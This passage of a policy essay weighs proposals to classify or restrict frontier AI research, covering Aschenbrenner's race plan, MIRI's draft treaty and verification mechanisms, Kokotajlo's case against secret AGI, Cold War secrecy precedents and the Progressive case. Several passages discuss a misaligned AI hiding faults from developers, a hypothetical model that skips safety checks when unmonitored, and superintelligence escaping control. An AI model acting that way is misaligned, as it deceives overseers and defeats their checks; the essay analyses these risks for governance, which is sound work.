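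He also wants the lead for safety. Developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment, for instance if they were no longer sure they could control a self-improving system. A two-year lead would leave time for that, but a country only two months ahead probably would not dare to stop. He thinks an arms-control treaty is unlikely while the race is close, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. But once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous uses.

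A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. American laboratories could keep all their secrets from China and still race each other. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner writes that Western laboratories would have to coordinate before any of them could slow down, and he expects them to merge, more or less voluntarily, into one government-backed project. His safety argument therefore requires someone with the power to make every leading laboratory stop, as well as classification. Harris and Harris want checks that allow a national project to halt if controlling the AI looks too difficult.

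### Security or classification in law

A laboratory could adopt many of these measures without any of its research becoming secret in law. But Aschenbrenner wants clearances, SCIFs and prison for leakers, which together amount to classification, though he does not propose a born-secret statute. He expects the laboratories to work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner says literal nationalisation is possible but not what he mainly expects.

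Officials could classify research done under a defence contract, but not the same discovery made at a laboratory that had stayed outside the project and paid for its own work. Aschenbrenner's plan avoids this gap only if every leading laboratory joins.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, asks for classification more directly. Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. His article, in the national security publication War on the Rocks, responds to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to make laboratories disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but points out that it does nothing to stop spies. He would sort AI models into three levels:

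- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from minimal disclosure.
- Intermediate-risk models would face mandatory transparency and safety tests, with "state-enforced secrecy" for the most sensitive parts, such as weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models, and the techniques for making them, would become state secrets under a new kind of classification. Staff would need federal vetting and clearances, and the government would audit the data centres.

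The classification level would depend on what a model can do, for example whether it can plan strategically, act on its own or serve military purposes. Arnold wants a task force of laboratory executives, independent scientists and security officials to set the thresholds between levels. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary.

This scheme is easier to defend than a rule covering everything about training large models, because it would leave most AI development unrestricted. It works better for weights than for methods. Officials can test a finished model and assign it a level, but researchers often discover a method before anyone has built the model that will use it. The same method may also improve harmless models. Arnold does not explain how anyone would decide whether a two-page description of a cheaper training method is a state secret.

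Harris and Harris ask for protection rather than a new category of secret information. One of their proposals would even have the government quickly declassify intelligence that could help laboratories defend themselves.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a proposal that drew more attention but did not ask for AI research to be classified. In its annual report of November 19, 2024, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. This was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, and Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* describes every AI policy researcher's phone going off at once. The original Manhattan Project was extremely secret, but the Commission used the name to mean a fast, well-funded national effort. It stressed partnership with private companies and gave no specific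 investment strategy, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

Congress has shown more interest in security advice than in classification. Arnold backed a bipartisan bill that would have the National Security Agency write an "AI Security Playbook", and ClearanceJobs describes a similar provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act. The playbook would cover insider threats, staff vetting, counterintelligence and the protection of model weights. ClearanceJobs compares these measures to the protection of classified programmes, but the playbook would not classify any research.

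### How the 2024 forecasts have held up

Aschenbrenner's description of laboratory security is partly out of date. In 2024 he wrote that the laboratories did almost no background checks, barely separated their teams, and let secrets slip at San Francisco parties. By April 2025 researchers were telling Harris and Harris that security had improved somewhat but was still far too weak to stop a hostile state. One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable model, and said managers had left them unfixed for months. More recently, OpenAI reportedly limited its research on breaking encryption to staff who need to know about it. That is the kind of separation Aschenbrenner wanted, and the company could do it without a secrecy law.

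He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, so by mid-2026 at the latest. Public evidence does not settle whether this happened. Because successful spying may leave no public trace, the forecast is very hard to disprove and should not count for much until someone produces evidence.

Aschenbrenner's assessment of Chinese AI went out of date sooner. He rated China's models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American laboratories, and predicted that China would get stuck unless it stole breakthroughs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1, then OpenAI's best public model, on many important tests. Aschenbrenner had correctly guessed that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, would drive the next advances, but he did not expect a Chinese company to publish its own version so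 soon. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on o1's answers, according to AI Frontiers. If so, securing o1's weights would not have prevented it, because the answers came from a product that OpenAI was selling. We cannot infer the size of the current American lead from R1's results, which are nearly two years old.

His forecasts about automation and politics have held up better. He expected AI to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, though engineers do much besides writing code. He also expected Washington to become seriously alarmed around 2026 or 2027, and the Anthropic export controls and the Super Intelligence Force both came in 2026.

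Aschenbrenner predicted a government project in which the laboratories would merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. None of this had happened by early December 2026, but his forecast runs until 2028.

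## The case for classifying to stop dangerous research from spreading

Aschenbrenner wants secrecy so that the United States can reach superintelligence first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants to restrict research so that nobody builds it until people know how to do so safely. Its researchers think that a superintelligence built with today's methods would probably escape human control and cause human extinction, whichever country built it. If they are right, an American lead offers little protection, and a new training method is as dangerous in the United States as in China.

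Four MIRI researchers drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress in general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. The researchers admit that governments are not yet willing to sign it, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it.

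Some politicians already want to ban superintelligence. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported in September on bills in the United States and Britain. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the sponsors are the British MP Alex Sobel and, in America, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. A ban on the finished system leaves open which research leading to it would be illegal, a question MIRI tries to answer in its draft.

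### Why limits on chips would not be enough

The draft treaty first limits computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that are expensive and hard to hide. It would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs), about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

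Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Aschenbrenner uses roughly the same figure to show how much America's secrets are worth. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone.

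Governments could keep lowering the limits on computing power, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed. Scher and colleagues reply that the limits would eventually reach home computers, which they say governments may be unable to monitor and should not monitor. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

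Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a halt last. They are right that chip limits alone would become less effective as algorithms improve, though perhaps more slowly than the past trend implies. Researchers made past improvements with more chips each year, and a treaty would take many of those chips away. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the same institute, lists how algorithmic progress depends on computing power as an open question.

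### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- Training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computation needed.
- Ways to train models across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or to get around the computing limits.
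- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. A broader version, *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict any improvement to frontier AI's efficiency and all research into approaches other than machine learning.

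The Research Controls division of an international technical body would include a representative from each member country and would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited work. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could do, fund, teach, publish or otherwise help with prohibited work.

The body's director-general could move these boundaries immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval. Developers running monitored training could use only techniques on an approved list.

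Scher and colleagues cite Restricted Data as a precedent because it covers private discoveries by default, though they note that American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. They want the division to make everyday rulings on the boundary, as the National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear secrets. Under their proposal, a researcher who accidentally discovered a prohibited method would report it securely to a national agency, which would contain the information and inform the division.

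Article VIII would go further than the nuclear law, which stops private inventors from sharing their results, by forbidding the work itself. It would also restrict governments much more. The United States can use its nuclear secrets to build weapons, but no member of the coalition could use a prohibited training method. An American agency told of an accidental discovery would have to report it to a body that includes Chinese officials.

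### Checking that the research has stopped

Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the legal study *Governing AI R&D*, has looked at how governments could check compliance. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, leaves open which research to ban and considers three kinds of violator:

- A secret government project with strong security and perhaps hidden data centres.
- A known AI developer that generally obeys the law, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.
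- Academics and other researchers with few resources, who would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach.

He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense but would still make violations less likely.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves little else to find |
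| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software, review before publication | Inspectors must already know about the organisation |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, scanning requests to AI models | Hidden chips escape it |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from being built or copied, securing algorithms and data | It delays covert projects but cannot show that they have stopped |

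Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would work best against covert projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He prefers automated checks for known organisations, which could alert a human inspector only when something looked wrong. He adds that monitoring the people who can advance frontier AI might be feasible because there are few of them, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands.

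He expects that if governments made the research a crime, most companies and scientists would obey and investors would leave. His "informal estimate" is that effort would fall to about 1 to 10% of its former level. He gives no calculation, calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced.

Even the top of that range would make a large difference if progress were proportional to effort. At 10% of the old effort, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take about 40 years instead of four. But the remaining 10% could include a well-funded state project with some of the best researchers.

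AI systems could also replace the people who had quit. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. The threat of prison would not deter copies of a model running on hidden chips. A covert project would then need computing power but hardly any human experts. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for inspectors.

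### Secrecy for a race and secrecy for a halt

Barnett and Scher compare a halt with an American national project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted. They rate the national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate a halt as medium-risk for authoritarian rule and low-risk for the other two. These ratings are their own judgements, and Barnett and Scher favour a halt.

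Supporters of a halt would still back some of the same early measures as Aschenbrenner, who favors a race. Export controls on chips and better protection for weights and algorithmic secrets would preserve an American lead, and would also leave fewer places able to do dangerous research if governments later agreed to stop. Barnett and Scher add that merging the American laboratories could make a halt easier, because the government would have fewer developers to coordinate. Both sides could therefore support the same secrecy bill for a while.

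Scher's and Aschenbrenner's proposals would conflict once a treaty was in force. Scher's example of a covert violator is "a secret Manhattan Project for ASI", and Aschenbrenner's merged project, working in SCIFs and isolated data centres, would look much like one to Beijing. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. Aschenbrenner's security rules are meant to keep Chinese officials out of these places.

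The treaty would also protect people a secrecy law would punish. It would void nondisclosure agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Under an AI law modelled on Restricted Data, an American who gave the coalition details of a secret training run could face ten years in prison. A secrecy law meant to work alongside the treaty would need exceptions for inspectors and whistleblowers from the start.

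Nuclear arms control has combined secrecy with inspection. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the perimeter of former missile factories, weighed departing vehicles and sometimes x-rayed them, without going inside. They could do this because missiles are large. An AI training method can fit on two pages, so an inspector may have to read the code or question the staff, which could reveal the secret.

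Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only whether it breaks the rules. But foreign inspectors would need proof that the AI had reviewed all the code, and someone might trick the AI. Barnett and Scher raise the wider question of whether some laboratory security could do harm by hiding projects from other countries.

The two camps also disagree about the value of a lead. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead to leave time for a safety pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US had paused in 2025, the nearest Chinese company would have caught up in only about six months. They accept that their treaty would give up the American lead because they think nobody can use it safely.

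### Vague boundaries, intrusive monitoring and small computers

Many researchers would struggle to tell whether Article VIII applied to them. The method from the earlier example, which halves the computation needed for training, saves less computation than an average year of progress does. Its discoverer could reasonably doubt that this was a "dramatic" reduction, though a few such methods together would defeat the limits. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

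The draft would have officials rule on unclear cases and update the categories as the science changes. Scher's later paper adds that researchers at high-risk organisations could register their plans in advance, with software doing much of the review. He thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations, and that plans would be hard to review because it is hard to predict where research will lead. Quick rulings would be fairer to researchers than a born-secret statute that left them to guess what it covered. But they would also give officials great power over science, including the power to suddenly prohibit projects that had been legal.

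Critics could object to the monitoring methods Scher himself lists, which include stings, software on researchers' work devices and polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. He warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. His main remedy is to automate the monitoring so that it reveals only possible violations, and he notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

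Scher and colleagues also argue that the alternative is worse for freedom, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. This argument is odd coming from researchers who doubt that anyone could control such a system, but it may still persuade people who worry more about tyranny than extinction.

Inspectors could also miss research that needs little hardware, and many useful innovations have come from experiments small enough to hide. Scher replies that ideas which work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a covert group would eventually want a big cluster. If inspectors monitored all the known big clusters, they could check each training run for unfamiliar methods.

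Monitoring chips would make it hard for a few academics to turn a discovery into a frontier model. It would do much less to stop a government with a secret data centre, which could test a method and train the final model on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret data centres probably did not exist yet. They want an agreement soon, partly because governments may start building such facilities once they see how superintelligence could increase their power.

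## The case for openness, and for secrecy limited to narrow areas

Aschenbrenner would hide American AI research from China, and MIRI would stop much of it altogether. Some other writers consider secrecy itself a danger. They oppose building powerful AI in secret because they think the public should know that such a system exists and what it can do. Others would keep a few things secret, such as model weights, and publish most of the rest.

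A company could satisfy one of these views without satisfying the other. It could announce every new capability and never publish a training method, or it could publish most of its research while hiding its best model. People often confuse the two views because both conflict with a broad born-secret law.

### Building AGI in secret

In 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued against secret AGI development in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that a new capability usually exists inside a laboratory for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expected companies to hide AGI for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown. In the meantime, he expected them to use it to speed up their own research.

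Secrecy would leave very few people to check whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen specialists to study whether the AI is trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and White House officials to decide which of their warnings to act on. The specialists might, for instance, propose retraining the system so that people could monitor its reasoning. That would take time and money and make the system less capable, and it might seem unnecessary if the AI appeared to be behaving well. Officials would also hesitate to consult outside experts, since any of them could leak information.

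Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for faults that an AI would try to hide. Developers can notice and repair most faults, but an AI with the wrong goals might prevent them from doing so. If it was more capable than they were and had wide access to their systems, one such fault could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely result of a secret project is a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) that the people in charge believe is safe. Even if they were right, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

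He used to think that openness was the greater danger, because it would intensify the race and the least careful developer might win. He now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening anyway. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, but the Soviet Union still found out about it.

This does not fully answer Aschenbrenner, who mainly wants to protect methods. China could know that an American company had built AGI without knowing how to build it. An announcement might also help other American companies, which presumably spy on each other less than China spies on them, or persuade a government to spend far more on catching up. Kokotajlo admits he isn't confident in his view.

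He proposes a compromise. Once a company's models passed certain test scores, it would publish its best internal results on every important capability. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a document arguing that its systems do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission. The weights would stay secret so that terrorists couldn't get them.

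Kokotajlo thinks these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety work. The range is a guess, and people who can only question a model will miss some things its developers can see. But outsiders would not have to find many faults to improve on the work of a few dozen people under pressure.

### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who joined the Allied bomb project in 1943, opposed secrecy for a different reason, because he thought it would cause an arms race. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), he published parts of the memoranda he had given American leaders, starting with one for President Roosevelt in July 1944.

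Bohr warned Roosevelt that a permanent danger to everyone could outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. Countries had begun secret atomic research partly because they feared being left behind, and secrecy made them more suspicious of each other. A treaty could not end this competition if its members could still prepare weapons in secret. Countries would have to open their research, industry and military preparations to one another, in exchange for a guarantee of common security. He wanted the United States to raise the subject early, because an offer made once the weapons were ready would look like a threat.

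In 1948 he suggested that the United States offer the Soviet Union immediate, mutual openness. He thought a government that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. He conceded that the proposal might seem utopian. The United States never made the full offer, so we cannot know whether it would have worked.

The late Cold War offers some indirect evidence for openness. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Soviet openness between 1986 and 1989 with helping to end the nuclear arms race. Soviet scientists opened parts of the weapons and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny. But Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted better relations with the West, so it is hard to tell how much the openness achieved by itself.

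Bohr wanted mutual openness, so his argument does not show that American laboratories should publish while Chinese ones stay silent. Parts of his plan would also be hard to apply to AI. He expected inspection to work because making bomb material takes distinctive industrial effort. Building large data centres takes such effort too, but developing training methods does not. He also wanted everyone to have full information about scientific discoveries, so he would have opened far more than Kokotajlo would.

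### The cryptographers' compromise

The case for narrow secrecy draws heavily on an American dispute over cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, published principles that underlie modern cryptography. They had not used any classified material, but the NSA regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). The agency was treating cryptography as born secret, although no statute made it so.

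In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineering society that had published Hellman's work that it might be breaking arms-export laws. The agency's new director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own. Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that October, and the government took no action.

The following year brought a stronger intervention, described in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face prison. It gave no reason or end date. After protests, it withdrew the order within months.

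Inman first tried to get a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but the NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival". In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed.

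The group recommended a voluntary system instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the President's science adviser, but would be free to ignore the result. Davida, a member, dissented. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge of working systems, and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

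By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in only two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. But Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged the system a failure because most researchers ignored it. Both accounts could be right. Forty-six papers is a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year, but the count leaves out researchers who submitted nothing. The NSA worried about missing a single "blockbuster" paper, and a voluntary system could not rule that out.

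The reviews continued for about a decade. Inman told Stanford Magazine that the system "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. He also said that foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, which limited the damage to American spying. Looking back, he would have asked how quickly the researchers could make encryption available to protect companies and the government. The research he had tried to control now secures most encrypted internet traffic, which suggests that a born-secret law would have done great harm that officials did not foresee.

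AI would be harder to review this way. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and a government agency that understood their work and used it daily. Wallerstein doubted that other fields had these advantages. A few frontier laboratories might be able to copy the arrangement, and the NSA's reported request to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 resembles it. But those companies publish only some of their research, so a review of papers would miss much of what they know.

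### The Corson report and Directive 189

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from Western science. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, examined the problem in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), often called the Corson report. The panel agreed that a great deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but found that very little of it came from universities or open publication.

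It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries that guard it equally well.

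The panel wanted the government to consider classifying research it paid for if the work would clearly lead to military products within a short time. For a small "gray area" of research that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the government could bar certain foreign nationals from a project it funded, or ask to see papers when the authors submitted them. An agency would have 60 days to request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

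These conditions would probably exclude much of today's AI research. The field moves quickly and its methods have military uses, but the United States is often not their only source. DeepSeek's efficient training techniques, for instance, would have failed the last condition. A secret American method could still meet it, though officials would need to know what Chinese laboratories had already discovered.

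President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The White House said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, officials were to use classification. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* later described this as current policy. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed to a loophole that could allow further controls.

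The directive gives frontier laboratories little protection. It covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A company's privately funded, unpublished training method meets neither condition. An academic who studies AI with a federal grant has a much better claim to protection.

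Export controls do not apply to fundamental research, but the Congressional Research Service notes that researchers lose this exemption if they let the government review their results before publication. A laboratory that accepted such review as a mild alternative to classification might then need licences to share the work with its foreign staff.

### Guarding the weights without a secrecy law

The modern version of narrow secrecy would protect model weights and the most valuable methods. Laboratories would still publish what their models can do, why they consider them safe and what has gone wrong. The protection could be as strong as Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels, at which a laboratory could defend its AI systems against the most capable states.

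The Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a plan for a national programme to make this level of security possible within two to three years. Government researchers would develop hardware that resists tampering and rewrite vulnerable software. Security agencies would help companies screen staff who handle sensitive systems and limit how fast anyone could copy data out of those systems. Every three months the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state might, sometimes using an employee's login.

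The buildings would be the hardest part, because the plan assumes that no existing data centre could withstand such attacks while making full use of frontier models. The government would start with small sites that run finished models but do not train them. It would then spend tens of billions of dollars on full-sized sites, which it would own and run with private partners.

The plan would let the country prepare these defences before deciding whether to use them. Its backers say preparing them would not slow AI down. Moving research into such sites probably would slow it down.

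None of this would make a discovery legally secret. Some employees would get clearances so that the government could tell them about threats, but a company could still publish its own research. The government-owned data centres might be an exception, because officials can classify information that the government controls and might argue that this includes results produced in its buildings. A law or the contracts would need to specify who controls the results before anyone uses the centres.

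### What the laboratories would publish

The Institute for Progress also published detailed ideas about disclosure. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, asked for more openness about AI that automates AI research. They want companies to share five kinds of information:

- What drives AI progress in general, such as data, algorithms and computing power.
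- How well AI can perform particular research tasks.
- How far each company has automated its own research.
- How each company manages the risks of doing so, and what incidents have occurred.
- The documents that set out how each company's models should behave.

Under this proposal, Congress would require companies to be open about risk management, incidents and the intended behaviour of their models, and would protect whistleblowers. Companies would share scientific information voluntarily, which would revive an earlier practice. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020. Particularly sensitive information might go only to the government, and a breakthrough that foreign companies lacked might stay secret.

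Fist and colleagues think rivals would gain little, because most frontier companies in America and China probably already understand the general trends. This is plausible for broad measurements, but a company deciding whether to publish a particular result may not know what its Chinese competitors know. Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the American lead over China, so openness about risk need not mean giving up competition.

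Two bills introduced in 2026 contain parts of this approach. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish how they decide to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from that use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover unreleased models. Confidential reports would inform officials without giving the public the information Kokotajlo wants it to have.

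### Disclosing a risk without the method

Narrow secrecy works only if a laboratory can explain a danger without teaching rivals how to build the dangerous system. Suppose a laboratory finds that an unreleased model it uses to write training software skips safety checks when there are no signs of monitoring. Its engineers trace the behavior to a new training method that rewards finishing long jobs quickly. That method is also the main reason the model is so capable.

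| Information | What an outsider needs it for | What a rival could gain | Who might receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model skips checks, and how often | Judging the danger and testing other models for it | Very little | Everyone |
| What the model can do, and its role in the company | Judging how much harm it could cause | Evidence that such a model is possible | Everyone, in general terms |
| The exact tests | Repeating the finding | A way to train models to pass them | Outside testers, with some tests held back |
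| The training method | Judging whether the repair will last | A more capable model | Officials or vetted auditors |
| The weights | Little that monitored access would not provide | The whole model | Nobody outside |

The company could therefore warn people without revealing much. Kokotajlo similarly argues in the AI Futures Project essay that the arguments in a safety case would not help China race faster. The NSA's encryption warning in December 2026 also gave no details of the weaknesses, though this meant outsiders couldn't judge for themselves how urgent the danger was.

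The training method is harder to deal with. Without it, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the company has removed the bad behavior or only made it harder to detect. But even a vague explanation, such as that rewards for speed caused the problem, could show competitors that such rewards are worth trying. Vetted auditors could examine the details and publish their verdict, but the public would have to trust them.

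Sometimes the result itself is the sensitive information. Publishing Fermi's graphite measurements might have helped the German project, even though they did not describe how to build a bomb. Similarly, a company might be unable to explain why its model is dangerous without revealing which line of research succeeded.

Giving outsiders access to the model would let them find faults without being told the method. But a rival might pose as a researcher and train its own model on the answers, as OpenAI has suggested DeepSeek did with o1. The heavy monitoring in Kokotajlo's proposal would make this harder, but a company could not watch 10,000 researchers as closely as its own staff.

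## Whether US law would allow AI research to be classified

A law that made private AI research secret would stop people from publishing their own work. Someone would almost certainly challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. No court has ruled on such a law. The closest precedent is a 1979 case about the hydrogen bomb, which ended before an appeals court decided it.

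### What nuclear law may already cover

The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons information ("Restricted Data") no matter who creates it. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the restriction could cover information produced by a language model. If a model gives a user working instructions for a nuclear bomb, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model pieced the instructions together from public sources.

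US law might treat open and closed models differently. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be restricted. Filtering an open-weight model is extremely difficult. If people can extract nuclear secrets from its weights, then the weights, or the part that holds the secrets, might have been Restricted Data since training. Publishing them would be an irreversible disclosure.

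Zhang and Henderson suggest that prosecutors could prove the "reason to believe" required for the lesser disclosure offence by citing developers' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that models were getting closer to posing real nuclear, chemical and biological risks. Such evidence would make a company that warned the public easier to prosecute than one that kept quiet. The government could also act before a leak, because the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" break the Act.

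This argument does not extend to AI methods in general. A cheaper way to train a model, for example, is not nuclear data. The government could claim that the method "concerns" weapon design because a model trained with it might design a weapon, but by that reasoning the Act would also cover computer chips and much of mathematics.

Zhang and Henderson doubt that secrecy is the right tool even for nuclear information if ordinary people can reconstruct the secrets with AI. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information.

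### The Progressive case

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its title was "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It." Morland wanted citizens to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons, and his editor thought official secrecy was oppressive and ineffective.

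The magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it, so the government sued for a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication.

*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, sets out two government arguments. The first was that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. The physicist Hans Bethe, whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950, supported this in a sworn statement. The second was that the government could classify public facts if they became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The magazine replied that any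 diligent person could find the information, and that other countries already had it or could get it.

Judge Warren sided with the government. He doubted anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

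His main reason was that wrongly allowing the article might help cause a nuclear war. Wrongly stopping it would seriously damage free speech, but a later court could correct that mistake. Before ruling, he offered the two sides mediation, an idea from the Federation of American Scientists, which warned that other technologies such as genetic engineering could bring similar conflicts. The mediation did not go ahead, and on March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would last until a final decision. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

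The ruling gives limited support to the claim about combining public facts. Judge Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources, and that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. He therefore did not have to decide whether a combination of purely public facts can be secret, though he did say that courts should consider the skill needed to choose and assemble such facts. The undecided question matters for Zhang and Henderson's argument because a model might produce a bomb design entirely from public documents.

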